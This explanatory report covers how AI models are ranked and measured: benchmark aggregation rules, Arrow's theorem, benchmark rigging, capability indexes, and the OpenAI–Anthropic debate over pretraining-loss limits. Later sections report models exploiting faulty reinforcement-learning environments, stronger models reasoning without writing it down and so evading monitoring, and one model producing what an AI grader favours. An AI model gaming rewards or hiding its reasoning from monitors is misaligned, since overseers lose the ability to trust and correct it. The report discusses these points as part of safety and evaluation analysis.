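OpenAI partly addresses this problem by reporting success separately for each range of job lengths, so an increase in long jobs can't lower the figure for short ones. But two jobs that would each take a person three hours can still be very different, and the company warned, as iXBT reported, that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The warning implies that the rise from 23% to 46% isn't adjusted for changes in the kind of work. Researchers may also have learned which monitoring or coding jobs an agent can handle, and giving each kind of work a fixed weight wouldn't remove that effect.

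The change in mix probably doesn't account for the whole rise. OpenAI highlighted rates for three kinds of work, the lowest of which was 25%, for serving code. If those rates had been the same in March, no mix of the three could have produced that month's total of 23%. This is only a rough check, because the three rates may include jobs of other lengths, and agents may do even worse at kinds of work that OpenAI didn't highlight.

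The AI company Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). With those weights, a large increase in five-minute monitoring jobs would barely affect the figure. The mix of tasks could still change if researchers spent more of their time on work that suits agents.

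Someone who wants to know whether the agents have become more capable needs to compare them on a fixed mix of jobs, ideally by giving the same jobs to March's agents and October's. A manager who wants to know what share of delegated jobs the agents will finish can use the 46% unadjusted, because choosing suitable jobs is part of using agents well.

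## Ranking AI models across many tests

Giving March's agents and October's the same jobs removes the mix effect, but someone still has to combine the results. The same problem comes up whenever several models take one benchmark suite and no model comes first on every test. Four common rules for turning the scores into a ranking are:

- mean score, which adds up a model's scores and divides by the number of tests
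- median, which sorts a model's scores and takes the middle one
- win rate, which counts how often a model beats another model on the list, over all tests and opponents
- pairwise majority, which puts one model above another if it scores higher on more of the tests

With n tests and m models, and no ties, a model's win rate is

wins / [n(m − 1)]

In this made-up example, each rule puts a different model first.

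| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Test 2 | 45 | 55 | 66 | 65 |
| Test 3 | 50 | 55 | 57 | 40 |
| Test 4 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Test 5 | 98 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Mean score | 49.6 | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| Median | 45 | 55 | 40 | 45 |
| Win rate | 4/15 | 7/15 | 10/15 | 9/15 |
| Opponents beaten by majority | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Model A has the highest mean because of its score of 98 on test 5. Model B has the highest median. Model C wins the most head-to-head comparisons, 10 of its 15, but model D beats each of the other models on three of the five tests.

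### What a point is worth

In the mean, a point on one test counts as much as a point on any other. A comes last on three of the five tests, but its 53-point lead on test 5 makes up for that. So a test's influence depends on how widely its scores vary between models, even if all tests are weighted equally. Scores on test 5 span 68 points, while those on test 4 span only 15. If test 5 gave half as many points for the same answers, C would lead on the mean with 43.6 and A would come last with 39.8, even though the ranking on each test would stay the same.

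The median also compares points across tests, because it sorts scores from different tests into one list. Like median inflation, the median score ignores how far the other values are from the middle one.

Win rate and pairwise majority use only the order of the models on each test, so it doesn't matter whether a test is scored in percent or from 1 to 10. But they also count a 1-point lead as much as a 53-point lead. For example, C beat D by 66 to 65 on test 2. If D had scored 67, it would have had the highest win rate, with 10 wins to C's 9, although its mean would have risen by only 0.4.

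Win rate also gives the same credit for beating any opponent, whether it is a close rival or a model that nobody uses. Pairwise majority ranks C and D using only their scores.

### How often the choice matters

The rules tend to agree when one model is much better than another. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ranked models by average accuracy and by average rank, which gives the same order as win rate when there are no ties. The two rankings were similar. EngGPT2 was well ahead of the other Italian models on both, leading by more than 15 points in average accuracy.

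Leads at the top of a ranking are usually small. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) project used win rate as its main measure for years. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) switched to the mean score for a new suite of five tests, because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison and because tiny differences in scores can reverse the order on a test.

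The mean also had a problem on the new suite, where first place depended mainly on one mathematics test. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored high on that test and came first with a mean of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Claude was best on two of the remaining tests, and two other models were best on one each. Because the mean covers five tests, a drop of about 2.5 percentage points on the mathematics test would have erased Gemini's lead of 0.005. That test has 1,000 questions, so sampling error could account for much of such a drop.

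Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards to check how often the model with the better mean also won on most tests. In 34% of pairs on HELM's version of MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, the model with the better mean won on at most 60% of the subjects. On LiveBench, another suite for language models, the figure was 39%. In 35% of the MMLU pairs, someone could reverse the order by choosing a fifth or fewer of the subjects to remove.

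When Oh repeated the MMLU analysis with 7 to 57 subjects, the shares of doubtful pairs stayed about the same. Oh's explanation is that tests in a suite resemble each other, so each new one adds little independent evidence. Another, simpler reason is that the mean and the number of wins can favor different models, and more tests only make both results more certain. For example, a model that scores 10 points higher than another on 40% of tests and 2 points lower on the rest will lead by 2.8 points on the mean but lose on most tests, whether the suite has ten tests or a thousand.

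### Arrow's theorem

The rules that use only rankings have a limitation that no clever design can remove. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that applies equally to benchmarks, with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. A reasonable person might want a rule to meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three models.
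- It produces a consistent order, so that if P is above Q and Q is above R, then P is above R.
- If every test puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test decides every comparison regardless of the others.
- The order of two models depends only on how each test orders those two.

Arrow showed that no rule based only on rankings can meet all five conditions. Ranking the models by test 1 alone would meet all except the fourth, but it would make the other tests pointless. Win rate breaks the fifth condition, and pairwise majority breaks the second.

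In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) give an example with nine tests. It starts with three models, here called P, Q and R, and later adds a fourth, S.

| Tests | Order of three models | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 5 to 7 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 8 and 9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

With three models, P beats both opponents on four tests and one opponent on two, for 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 wins. Q also has 10 wins and R has 7. Zhang and Hardt divide by the number of tests times the number of models, which makes the win rates 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. (Leaving the model itself out of the count of opponents would change the fractions but not the order.)

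After S joins, P has 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 16 wins and Q has 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 19. P's win rate is 16/36, not the 17/36 printed in the paper, and Q's is 19/36. The tie has become a clear lead for Q, even though every test still orders P and Q as before. S finished below Q on all nine tests but below P on only six, so adding it gave Q nine new wins and P six.

With a tenth test, adding S can reverse a lead instead of breaking a tie. If that test ranks the models in the same order as the first four, P leads Q by 12 wins to 11 before S joins and trails by 19 to 21 afterwards.

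Pairwise majority avoids this problem, because S has no effect on the comparison between P and Q. But it can't produce a ranking here. P beats Q on six tests to three, Q beats R on seven to two, and R beats P on five to four, so whichever model the rule put first would have lost to another on most of the tests. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in elections.

The theorem doesn't apply to the mean and the median because they use more than rankings. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' means or medians, so it can't reorder them. But both rules need points on different tests to be comparable. Zhang and Hardt point out that a test with an unusually wide spread of scores can then dominate the mean, which comes close to letting that test alone decide the ranking. The mean also gives more credit for progress on a test where points are easy to gain than for equally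 impressive progress on a hard one.

### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem implies that every rule that uses only rankings fails on some set of results, but not that such results are common. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure how fragile actual test suites are. The claim that more diverse suites are less stable comes from their paper.

They defined diversity as how much the ranking of models differs across a suite's tests. It is 0 if every test gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are as unrelated as random ones. They measured instability differently for suites that use scores and suites that use rankings.

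For seven suites that average scores, the researchers worked out the effect of replacing some of the correct answers in a test's answer key with random ones. This pulls the models' scores on that test closer together but shouldn't change their order. It is equivalent to giving the test less weight, like halving the scores on test 5 in the made-up example. They then looked for the combination of these changes that would alter the final ranking most.

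For eleven benchmark suites that use win rates, researchers first ranked only the top fifth of the models. They then added whichever of the remaining models would most change the order of that top fifth.

More diverse suites were less stable in both groups. When the researchers measured instability by the share of model pairs that swapped places, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for the score-based suites and 0.61 for the rank-based ones. When they used the largest move by any one model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. At one extreme, the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst combination of changes swapped 54% of its model pairs. SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs swapped. In more than half of the rank-based suites, adding models could move at least one top model by half the length of the ranking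 or more.

These are worst cases, found by searching for the most damaging change, so they don't show how much a ranking moves in ordinary use. Some of the changes left a test with as little as about 1% of its influence. When every test on the Open LLM Leaderboard had to keep at least half of its answer key, the share of swapped pairs fell from 54% to 13%. The evidence for the rank-based suites is also weaker, partly because the researchers had to fill in missing scores to calculate diversity.

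Some of the link between diverse tests and unstable rankings is inevitable. If every test ranks the models in the same order, neither changing the weights nor adding a new model can reorder them. But a suite whose tests always agree is little better than a single test, and a buyer who needs a model for both law and programming wants to know if the best model for law is poor at programming. Instability in a diverse suite is therefore a reason to choose the weights for a particular purpose and publish the separate scores, rather than a reason to make the tests more alike.

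### Cycles and flips in HELM MMLU

Zhang and Hardt treated tests as voters. In *Beyond Arrow* (February 2026), Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues treated measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, as the voters within each of the 57 MMLU subjects. *Beyond Arrow* gives this example from the formal logic questions.

| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of output |
|---|---|---|---|
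| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers found a cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a subject counted if it contained even one cycle. Choosing three models out of 22 and three measures out of six gives 30,800 combinations to search in each subject. In a separate analysis of smaller groups, of three to nine models, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Many of those comparisons used several nearly identical measures of accuracy, which raised the 94% figure. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was 81%.

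Gordienko and colleagues tested whether adding a model could change the order of the others. In each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, speed and length, then added one more. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found an added model that flipped the order of two models already on the list. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked ahead of GPT-3.5 until Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved only Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed.

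### A reply to Arrow

Gordienko and colleagues argue that Arrow's first condition is too strong. A ranking rule for AI models doesn't need to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, only those that occur, and these often have a pattern. For example, large models tend to be accurate and slow.

One such pattern is single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black named in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Black proved that majority voting among an odd number of voters then never produces a cycle.

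With three models, this holds exactly when at least one of them never comes last, and that model can go in the middle of the line. In the formal logic example, each model comes last on one measure, so no such arrangement exists. The same is true of P, Q and R in Zhang and Hardt's nine tests.

The human aging questions in MMLU show this pattern. A newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest output. The older GPT-4 came second on the other two measures, so it belongs between the other two models, and it beats each of them on two of the three measures. The majority ranking is therefore consistent, even though a different model leads on each measure.

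Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 groups of models with 42 groups of measures, which gave 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The result depends heavily on the measures:

| Measures used | Settings | Single-peaked in every subject |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 415 | 411 (99%) |
| At least one measure of efficiency | 3,071 | 1,015 (33%) |

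The four accuracy measures differ mainly in how closely a model's answer has to match the expected text, so we would expect them to agree. Combining them hardly requires a voting rule. The 33% figure is more relevant to a buyer who has to weigh accuracy against speed.

The overall figure of 41% also depends on how the researchers broke ties. They used alphabetical order, and the figure fell to about 30% when they broke ties at random. Some of the 3,486 settings used four or six measures, and Black's guarantee doesn't cover an even number of measures.

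The pattern was much rarer on other data. One comparison scored seven conventional machine-learning methods on accuracy and two kinds of running time across 80 datasets. None of the datasets was single-peaked, and only four had any of the three patterns that the paper tests for. These patterns guarantee that majority voting gives a consistent ranking, but they aren't necessary for one, and voting gave a consistent ranking on 40 of the 80 datasets. On another 21, one method beat all the others, although the full ranking contained a cycle.

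For this reason, the most useful part of the reply may be its advice for cases where the patterns are absent. An analyst can check whether the majority results contain a cycle. If they do, one model may still beat every other, which is enough for a buyer who needs only one. If none does, the analyst can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose within that group by whatever matters most for the application. In 18 of the 19 datasets without an outright winner, this group was smaller than the full list of models.

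### Training for the test

A developer can also affect a ranking by training a model on a benchmark's questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues asked how many tests a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. Tests are again the voters, and the researchers assumed that training on a test gives the model a perfect score on it and changes nothing else.

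They did the calculation for every model in two suites. BIG-Bench Hard had 24 reasoning tests and 4,507 models, and HELM MMLU had 57 subjects and 22 models. These are the numbers of tests needed for the typical model, meaning the median across all models in the suite:

| Ranking rule | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) | HELM MMLU (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Mean score | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
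| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

A hypothetical model in the middle of a long ranking shows why the rules differ so much. It scores 50% on each of 24 tests, while the leader scores 76%, so it trails by 26 × 24 = 624 points in total. If training on a test gives the model a perfect score there, each such test adds 50 points, and 13 tests are enough to pass the leader on the mean. For the win rate, suppose the model beats 50% of opponents on each test and the leader beats 95%. The model then trails by 45 × 24 = 1,080 points, and a perfect score still adds only 50 points per test, so it needs 22 tests.

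Ranking by the median or by pairwise majority never requires a model to do well on more than about half of the tests. A model with perfect scores on 12 of 24 tests can lose to another model on at most the other 12. In the study, this was enough to tie for first place.

Models already near the top are more of a worry than the typical model, however, because their developers have more to gain from cheating and need to do less of it. Gordienko and colleagues also calculated what share of models could reach first place by training on five tests or fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard it was 0.98% under the mean, 1.04% under the median, 0.49% under win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. For models close to the top, pairwise majority was therefore at least as hard to game as win rate. On MMLU the two were equal at 5%, compared with 14% for the mean, but there were only 22 models, so 5% is a single model.

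The assumption of perfect scores may also favor win rate. Leaked questions often raise a score without making it perfect. If training added 20 points per test in the made-up example, training on all 24 tests would add 480 points in total, and the model would still be behind on the mean. But if many models have similar scores, a 20-point rise could move the model past most of them and add nearly as much to its win rate as a perfect score would. Win rate's advantage could then shrink or disappear. The study didn't test partial gains.

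The researchers also proved that finding the smallest set of tests to train on under win rate is computationally hard in general. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, since they found the exact answer for both suites with standard software.

### Two ways to move a ranking

Win rate is the hardest of the four rules to game by training on the tests, at least for a typical model. But unlike with the mean, anyone who can add models to the list can change the order of the others, just as adding S changed the order of P and Q. Popular leaderboards that rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers have a similar weakness. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in public voting data that including a single family of models could move an unrelated model by one to four places, though chance explained part of this.

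The list can also change for innocent reasons, because companies regularly release new models and withdraw old ones. A model's win rate can therefore fall from one month to the next even though its answers are the same, which makes win rate a poor guide to changes in ability. The mean is better for charting progress over time because it does not change when other models are added or removed, as long as the tests stay the same.

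A benchmark's organizers could reduce the problem by counting only wins against a fixed panel of models. New entries would then not change the order of existing models. But someone would have to choose the panel, and it would go out of date. Once most new models beat every panel member on nearly every test, their win rates would all be close to 100%.

Pairwise majority deserves more trust than its rare use suggests. The order it gives two models doesn't depend on which other models are listed, and near the top it was as hard to game as win rate. Its weakness is that it can produce cycles, but when Gordienko and colleagues checked both of their suites with tests as the voters, one model in each suite beat every other. This evidence is limited because it covers only two suites and only first place. HELM won't add much more evidence, because it entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according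 to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

For a buyer with a particular use in mind, a mean weighted to match that use is often the most natural choice. It is the only one of the four rules that takes full account of how much better one model is than another, which matters if a wrong answer does about the same harm on every test. If the tests' scales can't sensibly be compared, pairwise majority is safer. In either case, the buyer should choose the rule before the scores come in, as Furman wanted the Fed to do with its inflation gauge, because the developers of all four models in the made-up example at the start could truthfully advertise a first place.

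## AI capability measures that disagree

A mean score is hard to interpret when models have taken different tests. If a company skips the hardest test in a suite, its model's mean goes up. A capability index deals with this by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, produces the best-known index, which it describes in *Epoch Capabilities Index* as a single scale for comparing models over time.

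In a late 2026 argument about safety, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers limit themselves partly by pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with scores from these indexes, which ranked some of the same models differently.

### Fitting an ability score

The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ. Each benchmark j gets a difficulty bⱼ and a slope aⱼ. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

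score = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

This is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for a math index that Epoch built the same way from individual questions.

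Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, because the scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predictions the same. So a model at 150 isn't 15% better than one at 130 in any useful sense.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and their difficulties are 130 and 150. The formula predicts these scores:

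| Ability | Easy test (difficulty 130) | Hard test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |

Suppose one model took only the easy test and scored 73%, which gives it an ability of 140. Another took only the hard test and scored 50%, which gives it an ability of 150, so it ranks higher despite the lower score. This comparison works only if enough other models have taken both tests, because their results show how much harder the hard test is.

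When few models link two sets of tests, their scales can diverge. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to hugobowne's notes on *Epoch AI*, the overlap with public tests is too small for a direct comparison with Epoch's scores. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scores 164 on Epoch's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's.

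The table also shows why an index can still work when it includes saturated tests, on which strong models all score near the maximum. Moving from 160 to 170 adds only 3 points on the easy test but 15 on the hard one, so the fit places strong models mostly by their scores on hard tests. The easy test can stay in the index because it still helps to place weaker models.

A mean of test scores can fall when the tests get harder, even if the models stay the same. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how Artificial Analysis changed its tests twice in the week after GPT-6 Astra came out, dropping a saturated science test and adding harder ones. Fable 5.1 first led Astra by 66 to 61, then by 57 to 55, and then the two tied at 53, though neither model had changed. With a fitted index, harder tests wouldn't have lowered both scores, but they could still have closed the gap if Astra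 was relatively better at them.

The curve also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, which isn't true of every test. On MMLU, for example, guessing earns 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so honest scores stop at around 93%, as Understanding AI points out. For one of its other indexes, Epoch corrects for this with

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

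GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU. Rescaled so that a floor of 25% counts as 0% and a ceiling of 93% counts as 100%, that score becomes 96%, so the model had almost no room left to improve on this benchmark.

### What a single ability leaves out

The formula gives each model a single ability value, so the model with the higher value should score higher on every test. No one expects this to hold exactly, but the index is useful if a single general ability explains most of the differences in scores.

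Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's full index, 170 on its math version and 164 on its software version. The 6-point gap between math and software is small compared with the roughly 47 points between Astra and GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that scores about 119 on the full index. This suggests that the choice of subject makes little difference when comparing models released several years apart.

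This evidence is weaker than it looks, because newer models tend to be built with more data and computing power and so improve at nearly everything. Scores on two unrelated skills would both rise with release date, so they would be strongly correlated even if no general ability existed. Comparing models released at about the same time is a stricter test of the premise.

Among the leading models, Astra is 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the full index (166 to 164) but 3 points behind on software (164 to 167). A single ability score for each model cannot reproduce both results. A company buying a model to write software would choose the wrong one if it looked only at the full index.

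A 2-point lead is also small. According to Epoch AI, the best models improved each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5, which is 13 points on the published scale. At that pace, 2 points is less than two months of progress. The statistical error can also be larger than 2 points. In a set of scores Epoch AI published after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, that model scored 154.0 (range 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (range 149.0 to 157.0). Epoch has since changed its statistical method, partly to allow direct comparisons between two models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

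Fitting the slopes also sets how much weight each test gets. A test gets a steep slope and a lot of influence if its scores rise steadily with overall ability, and a shallow slope and little influence if it ranks models in an unusual order. The weights therefore reflect how well a test agrees with the others, regardless of how much anyone needs the skill it measures. If most of the tests cover math and programming, the "general" ability will be weighted toward those skills.

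### The case for pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage alone. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

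loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% has a loss of 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures these losses on part of its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

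Pachocki argued that small changes in loss have brought nearly all the surprising new abilities of language models. Benchmarks have to be replaced as models improve. The tests used for GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and today's tests would have been pointless for GPT-2. Loss should stay informative as models improve, and it might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

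Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss "and other measurements". Developers wouldn't cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date.

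The surprise is a reason for the proposal, but also a problem for it. Since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at 0.76, nobody can say what a limit of 0.70 would prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, also questioned how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower loss, since the models were improving in many ways at once.

Two of the four weaknesses Pachocki listed are that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about and that companies measure it on different text. Loss is an aggregate, an average over tokens, so the choice of text determines how much each kind of writing counts. A test on computer code favors models trained on a lot of code, which is why Pachocki warned against judging GPT-2 and GPT-3 by it.

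Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokens average four bytes of text and its loss per token is 0.8, while another's average five bytes and its loss per token is 1.0. Both have a loss of 0.2 per byte, so they predict equally well. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokens. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies report loss per byte.

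Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable. If that minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, but an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. Equal reductions in loss could therefore reflect very different gains in ability.

The remaining weakness is that loss doesn't measure anything developers add after pretraining. Pachocki's example was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This greatly increases what the model can do without lowering its loss. Anthropic's reply centered on this point.

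### Where loss and ability come apart

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The table combines Epoch's public scores with the losses and Anthropic index scores in Kaplan's reply, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

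| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 13 points a year. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

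Epoch's scores come from a different set of tests and put the four models in the same order, so the reversal isn't specific to Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Epoch's range for o3, 143.9 to 148.9, is entirely above its range for GPT-4.5, 131.4 to 139.3.

Kaplan concluded that a low loss guarantees at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out more ability than that. This is a serious objection to a limit on loss alone, but a less serious one to Pachocki's proposal, which was a limit on loss and other measurements.

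The conflict is also much smaller in recent data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the loss and index score of seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, including three unreleased ones. The two measures order only one of the 21 pairs differently. An internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). The large reversals date from 2024 and 2025, when developers first put heavy effort into reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would give them a reason to do so again.

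Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has the same problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because improving the model after pretraining had better returns. GPT-5 still scores 150 on Epoch's index, 13 points more than GPT-4.5.

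### Gaming the limit

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. 机器之心 lists several methods, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these has to weaken the finished product. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer could stay under a limit with almost no harm to its business. Even without deliberate cheating, teams that prefer to stay below a limit will tend to settle on methods that happen to produce a higher loss.

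A company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results to lower its score on a capability index, and Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch the lie. This is mostly convincing, but a model's score also depends on how long it may reason and which tools it has. Kaplan's own charts show Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models as released to the public. A limit based on an index would need rules about these settings, or developers could report low scores from tests that restrict reasoning time or tools.

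The third objection was that developers who couldn't lower the loss any further could take a smaller pretrained model and apply much more reinforcement learning, or even move some ordinary text prediction into that stage. Kaplan considers this more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a model may learn to exploit any that reward the wrong thing. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments helped cause some recent incidents. Kaplan also cited audits in which Anthropic's larger models appeared better aligned than its smaller ones.

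OpenAI worries instead that models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepted this, and acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But Kaplan expects the AI models that monitor for misconduct to improve as well. So the two companies disagree about whether hidden reasoning in stronger pretrained models grows faster than bad habits from heavier reinforcement learning, and neither the loss curves nor the index scores measure this.

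Kaplan didn't reject limits. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* describes combining an index of finished models, direct tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results, and loss would remain an early warning.

Combining measures requires a rule for when they conflict. Suppose developers set limits at a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145. If crossing either limit triggers a pause, GPT-4.5 triggers it through its loss and o3 through its score. If a model has to cross both, neither triggers it. The either-limit rule is harder to game because a developer has to keep both measures within their limits, but it will also stop more models that turn out to be harmless.

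### Test scores and work

A capability index measures how well models do on tests, but people mostly want to know how well they do real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared the two by having its staff grade six models by hand on tasks from their own jobs, using the standard it expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on Epoch's index, but Astra averaged 65% on the tasks and Fable 82%. None of the six fully met the standard on any task.

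Benchmark tasks usually state exactly what the model has to do, and a program or another AI model can check the answer. A research job also requires deciding which findings matter and whether a first attempt is good enough. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will like, but bad at understanding what the user wants. That could explain why Astra matches Fable on tests but trails it at Epoch's office.

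Epoch's result covers only one employer's research tasks, and another company might judge good work differently than its graders did. A benchmark collection has far more questions, but they cover much less of any particular job. An employer whose work resembles Epoch's should give the 17-point gap more weight than the tie. One that needs well-defined mathematics done might reasonably give the tie more weight.

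Artificial Analysis produces a third ranking, with Fable 5.2 first and Astra second. Its nine tests include office tasks as well as coding and science. Fable leads at its maximum thinking setting, but one setting lower the two are tied at 62, according to thezvi. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much the buyer is willing to spend.

How people use better models is another check on benchmarks. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 business departments after the release of GPT-5.6. Customers tended to shift more of their requests to the most capable models in departments where the model had improved more on a test of workplace tasks, with a correlation of 0.34. This accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and a correlation that size could easily arise by chance with only 19 departments. People may also ignore a useful improvement for months,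 so weak growth in use doesn't show that the test was wrong.

### When progress sped up

The same measures can also show whether AI progress has sped up. For this question, agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single result, provided that they aren't all wrong in the same way.

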